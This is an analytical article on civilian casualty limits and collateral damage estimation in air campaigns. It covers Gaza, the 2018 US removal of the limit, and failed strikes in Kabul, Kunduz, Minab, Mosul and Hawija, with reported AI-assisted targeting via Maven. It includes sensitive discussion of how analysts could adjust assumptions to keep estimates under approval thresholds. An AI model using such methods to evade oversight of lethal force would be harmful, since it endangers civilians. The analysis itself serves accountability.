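Against Islamic State, commanders with a limit of zero could still carry out strikes that might kill civilians, but they had to ask first. Gersten, by then a deputy commander of the campaign, sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. He said Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". The limit also varied with the target. Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

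### The limits in Gaza

Before October 2023, Israeli officers approved many strikes in Gaza only after concluding that the strikes would hurt no civilians. According to Kingsley, officers could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, and the limit rarely rose to 10 or more. The military had four levels of risk, which allowed zero, five, 10 or 20 civilian deaths. On 7 October, hours after the Hamas attack began, the military leadership made the highest level standard. Mid-ranking officers could then risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters at home with their families.

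Senior generals or politicians approved strikes on a handful of Hamas leaders, knowing that each strike would endanger more than 100 civilians. Another order, on 8 October, allowed each day's strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians in total. The military removed this daily limit two days later.

The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It called the conflict "unprecedented" and cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the fighters hiding among civilians and the tunnels under Gaza.

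A greater threat can increase the military advantage of attacking, so raising a casualty limit is not unlawful in itself. However, the threat to Israel does not make every low-ranking fighter an equally important target. The order reportedly set the same limit for a very wide range of targets, so officers still had to judge whether each target justified the harm to civilians.

Airwars, a group in London that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Kingsley reports that this was almost five times as many as Airwars had documented in any comparable period elsewhere. The higher limit probably contributed, but Israel was also attacking many more targets, using very large bombs and giving fewer warnings, so the comparison does not measure the limit's effect alone.

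### What a limit leaves undecided

A limit of 5 determines who may approve a strike, not whether the expected casualties are proportionate. If the warehouse contained only one broken rocket launcher, four expected casualties would be under the limit but probably excessive. If it contained rockets that a crew was about to fire at a crowded town, ten expected casualties might be lawful, although the local commander would have to ask for approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2015 that nothing in the method changes a commander's obligations under the law of war.

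Some critics have called the limit itself a war crime. Graham (2018) argues in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* that this charge fails because of what the International Criminal Court's statute requires prosecutors to prove about a commander's state of mind. Even if Graham is right, a particular strike under the limit can still be unlawful.

A fixed limit also does not account for the military advantage. In 2003, the United States launched fifty air strikes against Iraqi leaders, and Human Rights Watch found that none killed the intended person. After the first twenty or thirty failures, a commander should have expected less from the next attempt and accepted less civilian harm for it, but a limit of 30 estimated casualties would have stayed the same.

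Setting different limits for different targets partly solves this problem. An outsider can tell roughly how the military ranked its targets from the limits of 30 casualties for bin Laden and zero for a low-level commander, and a reviewer could check whether such limits were consistent. A limit of 30 means that a commander could accept that many casualties without seeking higher approval, but it does not show that 30 would have been proportionate.

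A casualty limit can easily come to be treated as permission. Gersten said that one purpose of the early American limits was to provide a number on which "lawyers could be told to stand down". If the limit was six and there were four people near the target, the commander could go ahead. The limit determined who could approve the strike, but a lawyer might still have good reason to think that four casualties were too many for that target. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, was also worried about how limits are read. He told the Times that mid-ranking officers might interpret the daily limit of 500 in Gaza as a quota to reach, though Israeli officials described it as a precaution that capped the number of strikes.

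A limit also gives planners a reason to lower the estimate. They can do this usefully by choosing a smaller bomb or a safer time, but they can also do it by changing an assumption. With a limit of 5, the invented strike needs higher approval at night because the estimate is 10. If the analyst accepts a report that half the residents have fled, the estimate falls to 5 and the decision stays local, even if everyone is still at home.

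Smaller changes can matter too. Suppose the limit is 9 and the analyst reduces the share of the apartment block inside the hazard area from 25% to 20%. The block's contribution falls from 4.5 to 3.6 and the total from 9.3 to 8.4, which the analyst rounds up to 9. The strike then no longer needs higher approval, even though the analyst judged the difference of five percentage points by eye.

A reviewer might not be able to tell an honest judgment from a convenient one by reading a single file. With hundreds of files, a reviewer or a computer program could look for an unusual number of estimates at or just below the limit, then check whether planners had changed the weapon or only the assumptions. This method would miss strikes that never had a proper estimate. A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all of its strikes on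 Iraqi leaders because of perceived time pressure.

Limits for individual strikes also do not account for cumulative harm. With a limit of 5 expected casualties, a commander could approve a hundred strikes with estimates of 5, for a total of 500, without referring any to a higher commander, but would have to refer a single strike with an estimate of 6. Israel's daily limit of 500 addressed this problem while it lasted. Officers would have reached it after 25 strikes that each endangered 20 civilians.

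The proportionality rule applies to each attack, which creates a related difficulty. States that judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole should also count the harm from the whole attack. Otherwise they compare the gain from many strikes with the casualties from one.

### The removal of the limit and the arguments about it

The Pentagon removed the casualty limit from American doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found such limits "either effective or useful", and the Pentagon listed the change among the lessons of the campaign against Islamic State.

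Gersten's experience partly supports the decision, because if senior commanders always say yes, asking them takes time without adding much protection. He also argued that a number fixed in advance cannot allow for the confusion and speed of war, and that commanders spend their careers learning to make these judgments.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected to the limit of zero in particular. He said it went far beyond what the law requires and that the delays gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. These are reasons to choose a higher limit or delegate more decisions, but not necessarily to have no limit.

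Garlasco thought the limit served little purpose because nobody could trust the estimates. But commanders also use the estimates to judge proportionality, and removing the limit would not improve them. Garlasco's objection seems a stronger argument for checking the estimates against real casualties than for dropping the limit.

Sarah Holewinski, then at Human Rights Watch and previously an adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the limit as a "forcing mechanism". She argued that without a limit or something like it, nothing makes officials discuss how much civilian harm they will accept when they enter a new theatre of war. The Basra strike gives this argument some support, since Central Command's review led to smaller bombs even though nobody refused permission.

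Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, made a similar point about commanders who rely on air power and are far from the people they might harm. He also said there was strong evidence that lower limits lead to less civilian harm. This is plausible, but a government that sets a low limit has probably told its forces to be careful in other ways too, so it is hard to know how much the limit itself reduces harm.

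Casualty estimation continued after the limit was removed, and American analysts still learn it. But the 2026 syllabus for their course does not explain what now makes a strike "high" at Level 5, or which estimates must go to a more senior commander.

Garlasco said that a broader approach, civilian harm mitigation, had replaced the limit. It includes training, tracking casualties and investigating strikes. The Pentagon began its version in 2022, but former staff told Allam that about 90% of the programme was gone by March 2026. Central Command cut its civilian protection team from ten people to one before the war with Iran, then restored a handful of the posts for the campaign.

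Current and former national security officials also told Allam that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Lowering the level of authorisation, like raising a casualty limit, means that fewer strikes go to senior officials for approval. A month after taking office, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the military's top lawyers, whom he has described as "roadblocks". Lower-ranking lawyers can still advise on strikes, but they may now be less willing to object.

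The public does not know what casualty threshold, if any, American commanders used in the war with Iran. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the number of strikes at 13,500 and reports that Maven, a software system that helps to identify targets, supported almost all of them. Cumulative harm is especially important with so many strikes. If each caused an average of only 0.1 civilian casualties, an invented figure, the total would be 1,350. The commentary criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule could catch harm that a limit on individual strikes would miss, but only if someone found out how many civilians the strikes had killed.

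## How estimates have failed

For some strikes, investigators or reporters have found out how many civilians died and what planners had expected. In the best-documented disasters, forces attacked the wrong target, relied on an outdated record, failed to consult a correct one, missed people who were indoors, or set off a second explosion much larger than that of their own bomb. Errors in arithmetic were seldom the cause. These strikes are evidence of how estimates fail, but poor evidence of how often, because they became well known for going so badly.

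### The wrong target

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 began with a misidentified target, as do most collateral damage incidents, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed about 170 Afghans and 13 American service members at the city's airport. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts followed one for about eight hours and watched men load it with containers that seemed to hold explosives. A drone then fired a missile at the car in a courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The strike killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

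Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. Once the analysts suspected the Corolla, they mistook a day of ordinary errands for preparation for a bombing. Said found that the team believed the car was a threat and did not know that children were there, although a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the main interpretation.

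The failure was in positive identification, which analysts are supposed to confirm at Level 1. A better hazard radius could not have saved Ahmadi, because the method does not count the intended target as a civilian casualty. Omitting the children was a separate failure, since a correct estimate would have included them even if the car had contained a bomb. The misidentification also distorted the other half of the proportionality judgment, because the team thought it was preventing a massacre at the airport when destroying the car had no military advantage.

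### Records of protected places

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran it, had given American forces its coordinates.

Central Command released its investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off in a hurry, without a full briefing and without the no-strike list in the aircraft's systems. They were looking for a government intelligence building that the Taliban had captured. When they entered its coordinates, their sensors pointed at an open field, so they searched nearby for a large building that fitted the description they had, and found the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed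 the match.

The American method exempts aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, so it did not require a casualty estimate for this attack. The no-strike list was correct. A simple program with no understanding of hospitals or the law of war could have measured the distance between the coordinates the crew sent and each site on the list, and raised an alarm if they were too close.

The same program would probably not have flagged the school in Minab, in southern Iran, because the target data listed the building as military. American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults.

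The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Using satellite images, The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had gone up between the two at some point from 2013 to 2016, that watchtowers had been removed, that the school had three public entrances, and that a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. But people who had heard the preliminary findings of the US military's investigation told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency's code for the building still marked it as a military target, and that officers at Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

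At least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database, the Modernized Integrated Database, also holds the no-strike list. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. Senator Kaine (2026), who wrote to the defense secretary about the strike, complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target.

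Repeated checks give much less protection if they all rely on the same record. Four reviewers who each miss one error in ten will all miss the same error only once in 10,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if they work from independent evidence. But the fourth reviewer adds almost no protection if all four read only the same false entry.

According to sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the target development software also displayed alerts that some of the intelligence on Iran was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The Decoder reports that the imagery behind the target was seven years old. The 90-day limit on images applies to the collateral damage estimate, so an analyst could in principle have met it with a new picture of the surroundings without updating the target's old label.

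The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026). It ruled out an errant missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base. If that is right, a correctly performed estimate could have left out every child in the building. The method counts civilians around a military target and people inside a dual-use one, but it would count no civilians inside a building that the database lists as purely military. The estimate for this strike is not public, so nobody outside the military can check what figure, if any, the commander saw.

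The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected its report. The Pentagon had not released its own investigation by late October 2026, although the officer in charge had submitted a first version in April.

### The role of AI in the Minab strike

There is good evidence that an American strike hit the school and that outdated target data contributed, although the Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility. The role of AI is much less clear, and the accounts have changed.

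In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officers and others who knew about the campaign blamed the people who had compiled the target lists. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound in Minab was probably on a list that Central Command had built over decades.

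In October, a Bloomberg investigation described a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes' summary, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the Maven system had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

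These accounts are partly compatible. People could have left a false entry in the database, Maven could have passed it on, and officers could have taken the recommendation as confirmation that the entry was correct. The disagreement is about whether the software made the officers less careful than they would have been with a printed list. To settle it, an investigator would need to know what Maven displayed, whether it showed the warning about old data, and what the officers did next.

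Reports also differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, does within Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Neither presents evidence that Claude selected the school.

### People nobody saw

On 17 March 2017, American forces bombed a real military target in Mosul al-Jadida, a neighbourhood of western Mosul in Iraq. Two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres of it. The bomb killed the snipers, but it also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died.

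Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the strike, did not know the civilians were inside. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led the investigation, concluded that Richardson would have judged proportionality very differently if he had known, and "would not have approved the engagement". Defense Daily drew these details from investigation files that Central Command released under the Freedom of Information Act.

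Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Richardson said planners did not make even an informal estimate, because the snipers were an immediate threat and earlier observation of civilian life in the area suggested the building was probably empty. The files conflict on whether anyone had warned of a high risk to civilians.

Seeing nobody is good evidence that a building is empty only if observers would probably have seen any residents. Suppose half the buildings in a district contain families, and a day of watching reveals 80% of those families. If observers see nobody at one building, the chance that a family is inside falls from 50% to about 17%. But people hiding from air strikes stay indoors. If observers would notice only 10% of the families, seeing nobody lowers the chance only to about 47%. An analyst who used the 80% figure for people in hiding would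 be far too confident that the building was empty.

The population density table might not have corrected the mistake either. The apartment block in the earlier example had an invented density of six people per 1,000 square feet. At that density, a building of 5,000 square feet would contain 30 people, so a planner who did everything correctly could expect 30 in a building where more than 100 had taken shelter.

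The investigation led Isler to recommend changes in tactics to protect trapped civilians. John Emery, who has written about ethical care in algorithmic targeting, told Defense Daily that the United States had been negligent because it had "assumed away" an obvious risk in urban warfare. He argued that forces should use the smallest possible weapon even if it might not destroy the target. The planners had alternatives, including a smaller bomb and low-collateral versions of the one they used, but the strike director said his team usually kept the low-collateral versions for places such as schools, mosques and hospitals. A smaller bomb might still have set off the planted explosives, so it is uncertain how many people it would have saved. Emery's criticism of the missing estimate seems stronger, because planners in a besieged city should assume that a building may be full of people unless they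 have good evidence that it is empty.

### Secondary explosions

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where Islamic State made car bombs. Planners knew there were explosives inside, but expected the damage to stay within the industrial area around the factory. The explosives blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians.

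The Dutch government publicly acknowledged its part in the strike only in 2019. In January 2025, an independent commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, criticised the Dutch forces for relying heavily on American intelligence and having too little insight of their own into the danger to civilians. The Netherlands was therefore poorly placed to check the estimate for the bomb it dropped.

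The method itself was also at fault, because it leaves out secondary explosions, an exclusion that the Joint Chiefs of Staff put in writing six months after Hawija. The difficulty of predicting the damage is only partly about physics. As a rule of thumb, the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive:

new radius = old radius × ∛(new amount ÷ old amount)

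If a bomb containing 100 kilograms of explosive sets off 12,500 kilograms of the same material, the amount of explosive is 125 times as large and the radius of the danger zone is five times as large. A radius of 40 metres becomes 200 metres, and the zone covers 25 times the area. An analyst can calculate this in seconds, but usually cannot know how much explosive the target holds or how much of it will go off at once.

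That uncertainty is a reason to give the commander a range. If the factory might hold from one to twelve tonnes of explosives, the analyst could show how far the blast would reach for different amounts. Leaving out the secondary explosion amounts to estimating that it would cause no casualties, which planners had good reason to doubt at a bomb factory.

### How often estimates fail

Five notorious strikes cannot establish an error rate. For that, someone has to examine a group of strikes without choosing them for their results.

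Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (The New York Times Magazine, 2017). They tried to find every strike in three areas that Islamic State had controlled, whether or not anyone had reported casualties. They visited the sites, interviewed survivors and officials, and compared their findings with satellite images and the American-led coalition's records. Of 103 coalition strikes, about one in five had killed civilians, which was 31 times the rate of one in 157 implied by the coalition's own figures. In about half of the fatal cases, they could find no sign of an Islamic State target nearby.

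A sample of 103 strikes is small, but chance alone cannot explain the gap. If the sample was random, the usual margin of error would put the true rate somewhere between 12% and 28%, and even 12% is about 19 times the official rate. A more serious limitation is that Khan and Gopal studied populated areas, where strikes are more likely to kill civilians than in open country, so their figure does not represent all strikes in Iraq. They could also have missed fighters who left no trace. But these limitations would need to have a very large effect to explain the difference between one in five and the official one in 157.

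Khan later obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, dating from 2014 to 2018. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), she combined them with visits to about 100 places where civilians had died. The assessments attributed only 4% of cases to misidentification, but at the places reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

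The sites were not a random sample, so 17% is not a reliable rate for the whole war. The difference between 17% and the military's 4% still makes sense, because misidentification is unusually hard to detect. If analysts mistake a family for fighters and watch a missile kill them, the record will describe a successful strike with no civilian casualties. The error comes to light only if someone brings outside evidence. This may also be why the 4% fits so badly with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's statement that most incidents start with misidentification.

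*Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* (2022), by Michael McNerney and colleagues, examines the coalition's 2017 campaign to take that Syrian city from Islamic State. It was published by RAND, an American research institute that often works for the Pentagon. The coalition had accepted responsibility for 178 civilian deaths, while other estimates ranged from 744 to 1,600, four to nine times as many. Without the original casualty estimates for each strike, we cannot tell from these death counts how far off the planners' predictions were.

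In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, McNerney and colleagues found that military intelligence concentrated on the enemy and left few resources for understanding the civilian population. This helps explain why planners could have a sniper's precise coordinates without knowing that families were in the same building. They also found that the military required stronger evidence than it said it did before accepting a report of civilian casualties, which lowers the official count.

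### How official rates come out so low

The coalition calculated its rate of one in 157 by dividing the number of strikes it accepted had killed civilians, 89 at the time, by the total number of its strikes in Iraq, more than 14,000. The total was nearly complete, because an air force knows which strikes it has carried out, but the 89 included only strikes where someone had noticed the deaths, reported them, matched them to a coalition strike and proved them to the military's satisfaction.

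Suppose that 100 of 1,000 strikes kill civilians. Witnesses or monitoring groups report 40 of them, and the military accepts eight of those reports. The official rate is then 0.8%, although the true rate is 10%. Every officer may have answered honestly, but the official rate counts the other 92 strikes as having killed no civilians.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, described the war with Iran in a similar way when he said that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" (The Intercept, 2026). That is 0.007%, but it compares investigations with munitions, and neither is a count of people. The investigation concerns the school in Minab, where more than 150 people died. According to EconoTimes, the UN mission found that two missiles had hit the school, so this one investigation covers two harmful munitions.

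An official told The Intercept that there were hundreds of Iranian cases, and that the one person assigned to them had not finished the cases from Yemen. With so few people investigating, a low number of investigations is weak evidence that few civilians died. The UN mission attributed 22 civilian deaths to an American strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. Central Command denies responsibility for the strike.

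Officials reply, fairly, that outsiders can mistake a fighter for a civilian, blame the wrong air force, or attribute a death from artillery to a bomb, and that the military has videos and strike logs that reporters cannot see. These are reasons to examine disputed cases using both the military's evidence and that of outsiders, but they do not justify counting every case that remains unproven as a strike without casualties.

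### Comparing estimates with outcomes

The obvious remedy is to compare many estimates with the casualties that investigators later find. The Joint Staff's 2010 *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* recommended this. A 2018 follow-up co-authored by Larry Lewis, who had also worked on the first study, found that the estimation process had "never been calibrated with real world data". The Pentagon's routine updates to the method may not fill this gap, because testing how far a bomb throws its fragments does not show whether planners usually know how many people are in a building.

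Lewis told Defense Daily that the recommendation had stalled because nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for championing such work and it had no dedicated funding. He could not say whether the software that analysts use for estimates, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool, had reduced civilian casualties. He did notice that strikes on buildings kept causing casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving the strikes.

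Lewis and his co-authors argued that recalibration should correct overestimates as well as underestimates. If estimates are too high, commanders cancel or restrict attacks that would have harmed fewer people than they feared, and an enemy who could have been stopped goes on fighting. A method that always exaggerates therefore carries risks too, although an underestimate is plainly worse for the civilians near a particular target.

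Underestimates are easier to find than overestimates. If the estimate is four deaths, a strike that kills nine people may attract reporters and an investigation, but one that kills nobody probably won't. When a commander rejects a strike because of a high estimate, there is no outcome to examine. Investigators who study only notorious incidents will therefore find mostly underestimates. To find overestimates as well, they would need to check a random sample of strikes, including apparently successful ones.

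They would also need to separate different types of failure. Suppose that 1,000 strikes have estimates totalling 100 casualties, but the real total is 300. Ten of the strikes, each with an estimate of zero, hit the wrong building and caused 150 casualties in total. The other 990 caused the remaining 150. Tripling every estimate would make the overall total correct, but the estimates for the 990 ordinary strikes would then be twice as high as they should be, and the estimates for the other ten would still be zero. The right correction is to raise the ordinary estimates by half and find out why planners chose the wrong buildings.

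### Errors that automation would repeat

Some errors come from the formula itself. A computer could replace the casualty factor's jump from 0.25 to 1.0 with a smooth curve. It could test thousands of possible impact points and report a range of casualties instead of one number. Given enough reliable data on outcomes, it could also detect that people in a certain type of building suffer more injuries than the tables predict.

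Such improvements would have made little difference to the five strikes.

| Strike | What went wrong | Effect of better arithmetic with the same information | What might have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul, 2021 | Analysts mistook an aid worker for a bomber | None for the driver | Someone with the job of challenging the identification |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Nobody matched the crew's coordinates with the no-strike list | None | An automatic comparison |
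| Minab, 2026 | The target data listed a school as military | Probably none | A recent image or a public map |
| Mosul, 2017 | The approving officer did not know about the civilians inside | None without evidence that people were there | Treating the building as occupied |
| Hawija, 2015 | The method left out secondary explosions | Some, if the method included them | A range of possible quantities of explosive |

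Of the five cases, Hawija is the one a better formula could most plausibly have changed, but the analyst would still have had to guess how much explosive was inside the target. In the other four, a faster calculator would only have produced the same estimate sooner, because the information entered would still have been false or incomplete.

Faster targeting leads to more wrong strikes in the same period, even if the error rate doesn't change. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Air Force Times. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the target records were wrong. A force that struck 1,000 targets would attack ten wrong places. If software let it strike 3,000 in the same time, it would attack thirty, and reviewers would have less time to check each target. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human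 approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions that rely on AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Software can also look for faults in the information used to estimate casualties. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school in Minab, which appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want programs to compare target records with services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. This could work well because a public map is independent of the military's database and may not share its mistakes. But the commanders in the Minab case reportedly already had automatic warnings about old intelligence and approved the strikes anyway.

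## What is recorded after a strike

To test a casualty estimate, someone has to find out how many civilians the strike killed or injured. American forces have two procedures that can supply this number. Combat assessment is routine, but it mainly covers the target. A civilian harm assessment usually begins only after someone has reported that a strike harmed civilians, so without a report there may be nothing to compare the estimate with.

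### Combat assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff cover combat assessment in instruction CJCSI 3162.02A, which they supplemented with an interim notice in 2024. Analysts assess the damage to the target and whether the weapon performed as planned, then advise the commander whether to attack again. A separate part of the process, collateral damage assessment, deals with harm to civilians and civilian objects.

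After the warehouse strike, an analyst could tell from a new image whether the roof had collapsed and whether the apartment building forty metres away was still standing. Counting the residents who died is much harder. An overhead camera can record people in the street, but not a family under a collapsed ceiling. Dust may hide the site at first, and the aircraft may leave for another target long before neighbours dig out the dead.

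Suppose the estimate for a strike is eight deaths, and the bomb kills two people in a yard and six in the house beside it. An analyst who counts only the bodies visible on the video will record two, so a correct estimate will look four times too high. This undercounting is worst for strikes on buildings.

In 2001, British targeting policy required assessors to determine an attack's collateral damage so that there could be an authoritative statement about whether the attack was proportionate and lawful. A damage assessment can't establish that by itself, because the proportionality rule depends on what the attacker expected.

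### Civilian harm assessments

When a report of civilian casualties arrives, military staff check whether American forces attacked that place at that time. If so, the staff gather evidence and decide whether the attack "more likely than not" harmed civilians. Commanders can also order a fuller investigation, as they did after the strikes in Kunduz, Mosul and Minab.

Central Command used this standard for three attacks in Yemen in April 2025. According to *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (Finley, 2026), it relied on American intelligence, imagery and open-source reporting. That list does not include site visits or interviews with survivors.

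Military investigators seldom visit the site of a strike because it is often in enemy territory, and sending a team could put more people in danger than the attack did. By the time the area is safe, families may have buried the dead and moved away. But investigators can telephone witnesses or work with local organisations, so the danger of a visit doesn't justify relying only on the military's own evidence.

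In May 2026, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). This is hard to accept as a general statement, because reporters had already used satellite images to study the damaged school in Minab. Such images might not show how many people had died in a hospital, but they could often show whether it had been hit.

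The "more likely than not" standard can also make the official death toll a poor statistical estimate. Suppose ten reports each describe five deaths, and each report has a 40% chance of being true. None meets the standard, so the official total is zero, although the expected number of deaths is 20 (10 × 5 × 0.4). If each report had a 60% chance of being true, the military would accept all ten and count 50 deaths, although the expected number would be 30.

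The standard is reasonable for deciding whether to accept responsibility for a particular attack, but anyone testing the estimates would also want to know how likely each report was to be true. The official count is more likely to be too low than too high, because the military has demanded more evidence than its stated standard requires. McNerney and colleagues argue in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* that assessments made after a strike deserve more attention because the military can learn from them, although some people consider them less important than preventing harm.

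### The official count for 2025

Congress requires the Pentagon to report each year on the civilian casualties of American operations. For 2025, the Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three attacks in Yemen. For 2024, it counted two killed and two injured, according to Singh and Ali (2026).

The three attacks were part of a seven-week campaign against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. On 6 April, a strike in the capital, Sanaa, killed five civilians and injured 25. On 17 April, strikes on the port of Ras Isa killed 80 and injured 171. On 28 April, a strike on a migrant detention centre in Saada killed 68 and injured 47, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Casualty estimates include injuries, so the three estimates should be compared with the total of 396 casualties rather than the 153 deaths.

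The independent counts are higher. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the campaign killed at least 224 civilians in at least 30 incidents. Mwatana for Human Rights, an organisation based in Yemen, counted 213 killed and 363 injured in 46 incidents from December 2023 to May 2025 (*Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen*, 2026). Of those deaths, 208 came during Trump's second term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two death counts are close, but this is only limited support for either if both organisations relied on some of the same local reports.

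The Pentagon and Airwars report mostly similar death counts for the attacks that both accept. Airwars counted at least 84 deaths at Ras Isa, where the Pentagon accepted 80, and three or four in Sanaa, where the Pentagon accepted five. Most of the gap between their totals comes from incidents that the Pentagon has not accepted. The official count covers about two thirds of the deaths that Airwars recorded but only a tenth of the incidents. If the Pentagon's figures for the three attacks it accepts are right, the other incidents killed an average of two or three people each.

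Those smaller incidents matter especially for testing estimates. American forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes in the campaign. Roughly 0.3% of them harmed civilians according to the official figures, and roughly 3% according to Airwars. These percentages are approximate, because one incident can involve several strikes, but a tenfold difference would greatly change an assessment of how often strikes rated "low" hurt someone.

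The gap may narrow, since Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen as of February 2026. The Intercept reported in August that all 15 remained under review, and an official told the outlet that the backlog "doesn't bode well for the war in Iran".

Airwars had referred all three accepted attacks to the military. Central Command might have found the deaths anyway, but the official record plainly benefits from outsiders who collect and submit local reports. In a place with no journalists, no internet connection or no organisation like Airwars, the same strike could easily leave no official record.

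CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's figure also leaves out the people killed in American attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Trump administration called the people on those boats "narco-terrorists". Leaving them out reflects a decision about who counts as a civilian, so better evidence of how many died would not add them to the figure. The Pentagon also acknowledged no civilian harm from its 2025 strikes in Nigeria and Syria.

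The attack on Ras Isa shows why knowing the outcome of a strike is of little use without the estimate. Most of the dead worked at the port. Central Command said it had attacked to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue and had not intended to harm the people of Yemen. If planners treated the port as a dual-use target, the American method required them to count the workers inside. But the Pentagon has not published the estimate, so the public cannot tell whether planners expected few casualties and were badly wrong, or expected scores and a commander accepted that.

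### The reforms of 2022 to 2024

Before 2022, each regional command largely developed its own procedures for handling reports of civilian harm. In August 2022, the Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. A department-wide instruction, DoDI 3000.17, followed in December 2023. The 52-page document covers preventing and responding to civilian harm, according to Military Times' *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued their own instruction, CJCSI 5840.01, in July 2024.

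Several of the changes addressed failures that earlier strikes had exposed. The Army reopened a school for "red teams", which challenge a plan's assumptions to help prevent mistaken identifications. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence gave commands expert help and trained their staff. The Army also began building a database of civilian harm, with a standard form for reporting incidents.

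The reforms included a duty to review and improve the method of collateral damage estimation. This duty is the reform most relevant to testing the estimates, because records of past harm improve later estimates only if someone uses them to change the method. The latest version of the method and CJCSI 5840.01 are both dated 31 July 2024. The Joint Chiefs of Staff may have revised the two together, but the new method is not public, so outsiders do not know whether the Joint Chiefs used casualty data to improve it.

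The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. But offices had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024. The committee tracked progress with a tool that relied on offices to report their own work, and an official described the data as incomplete and inaccurate.

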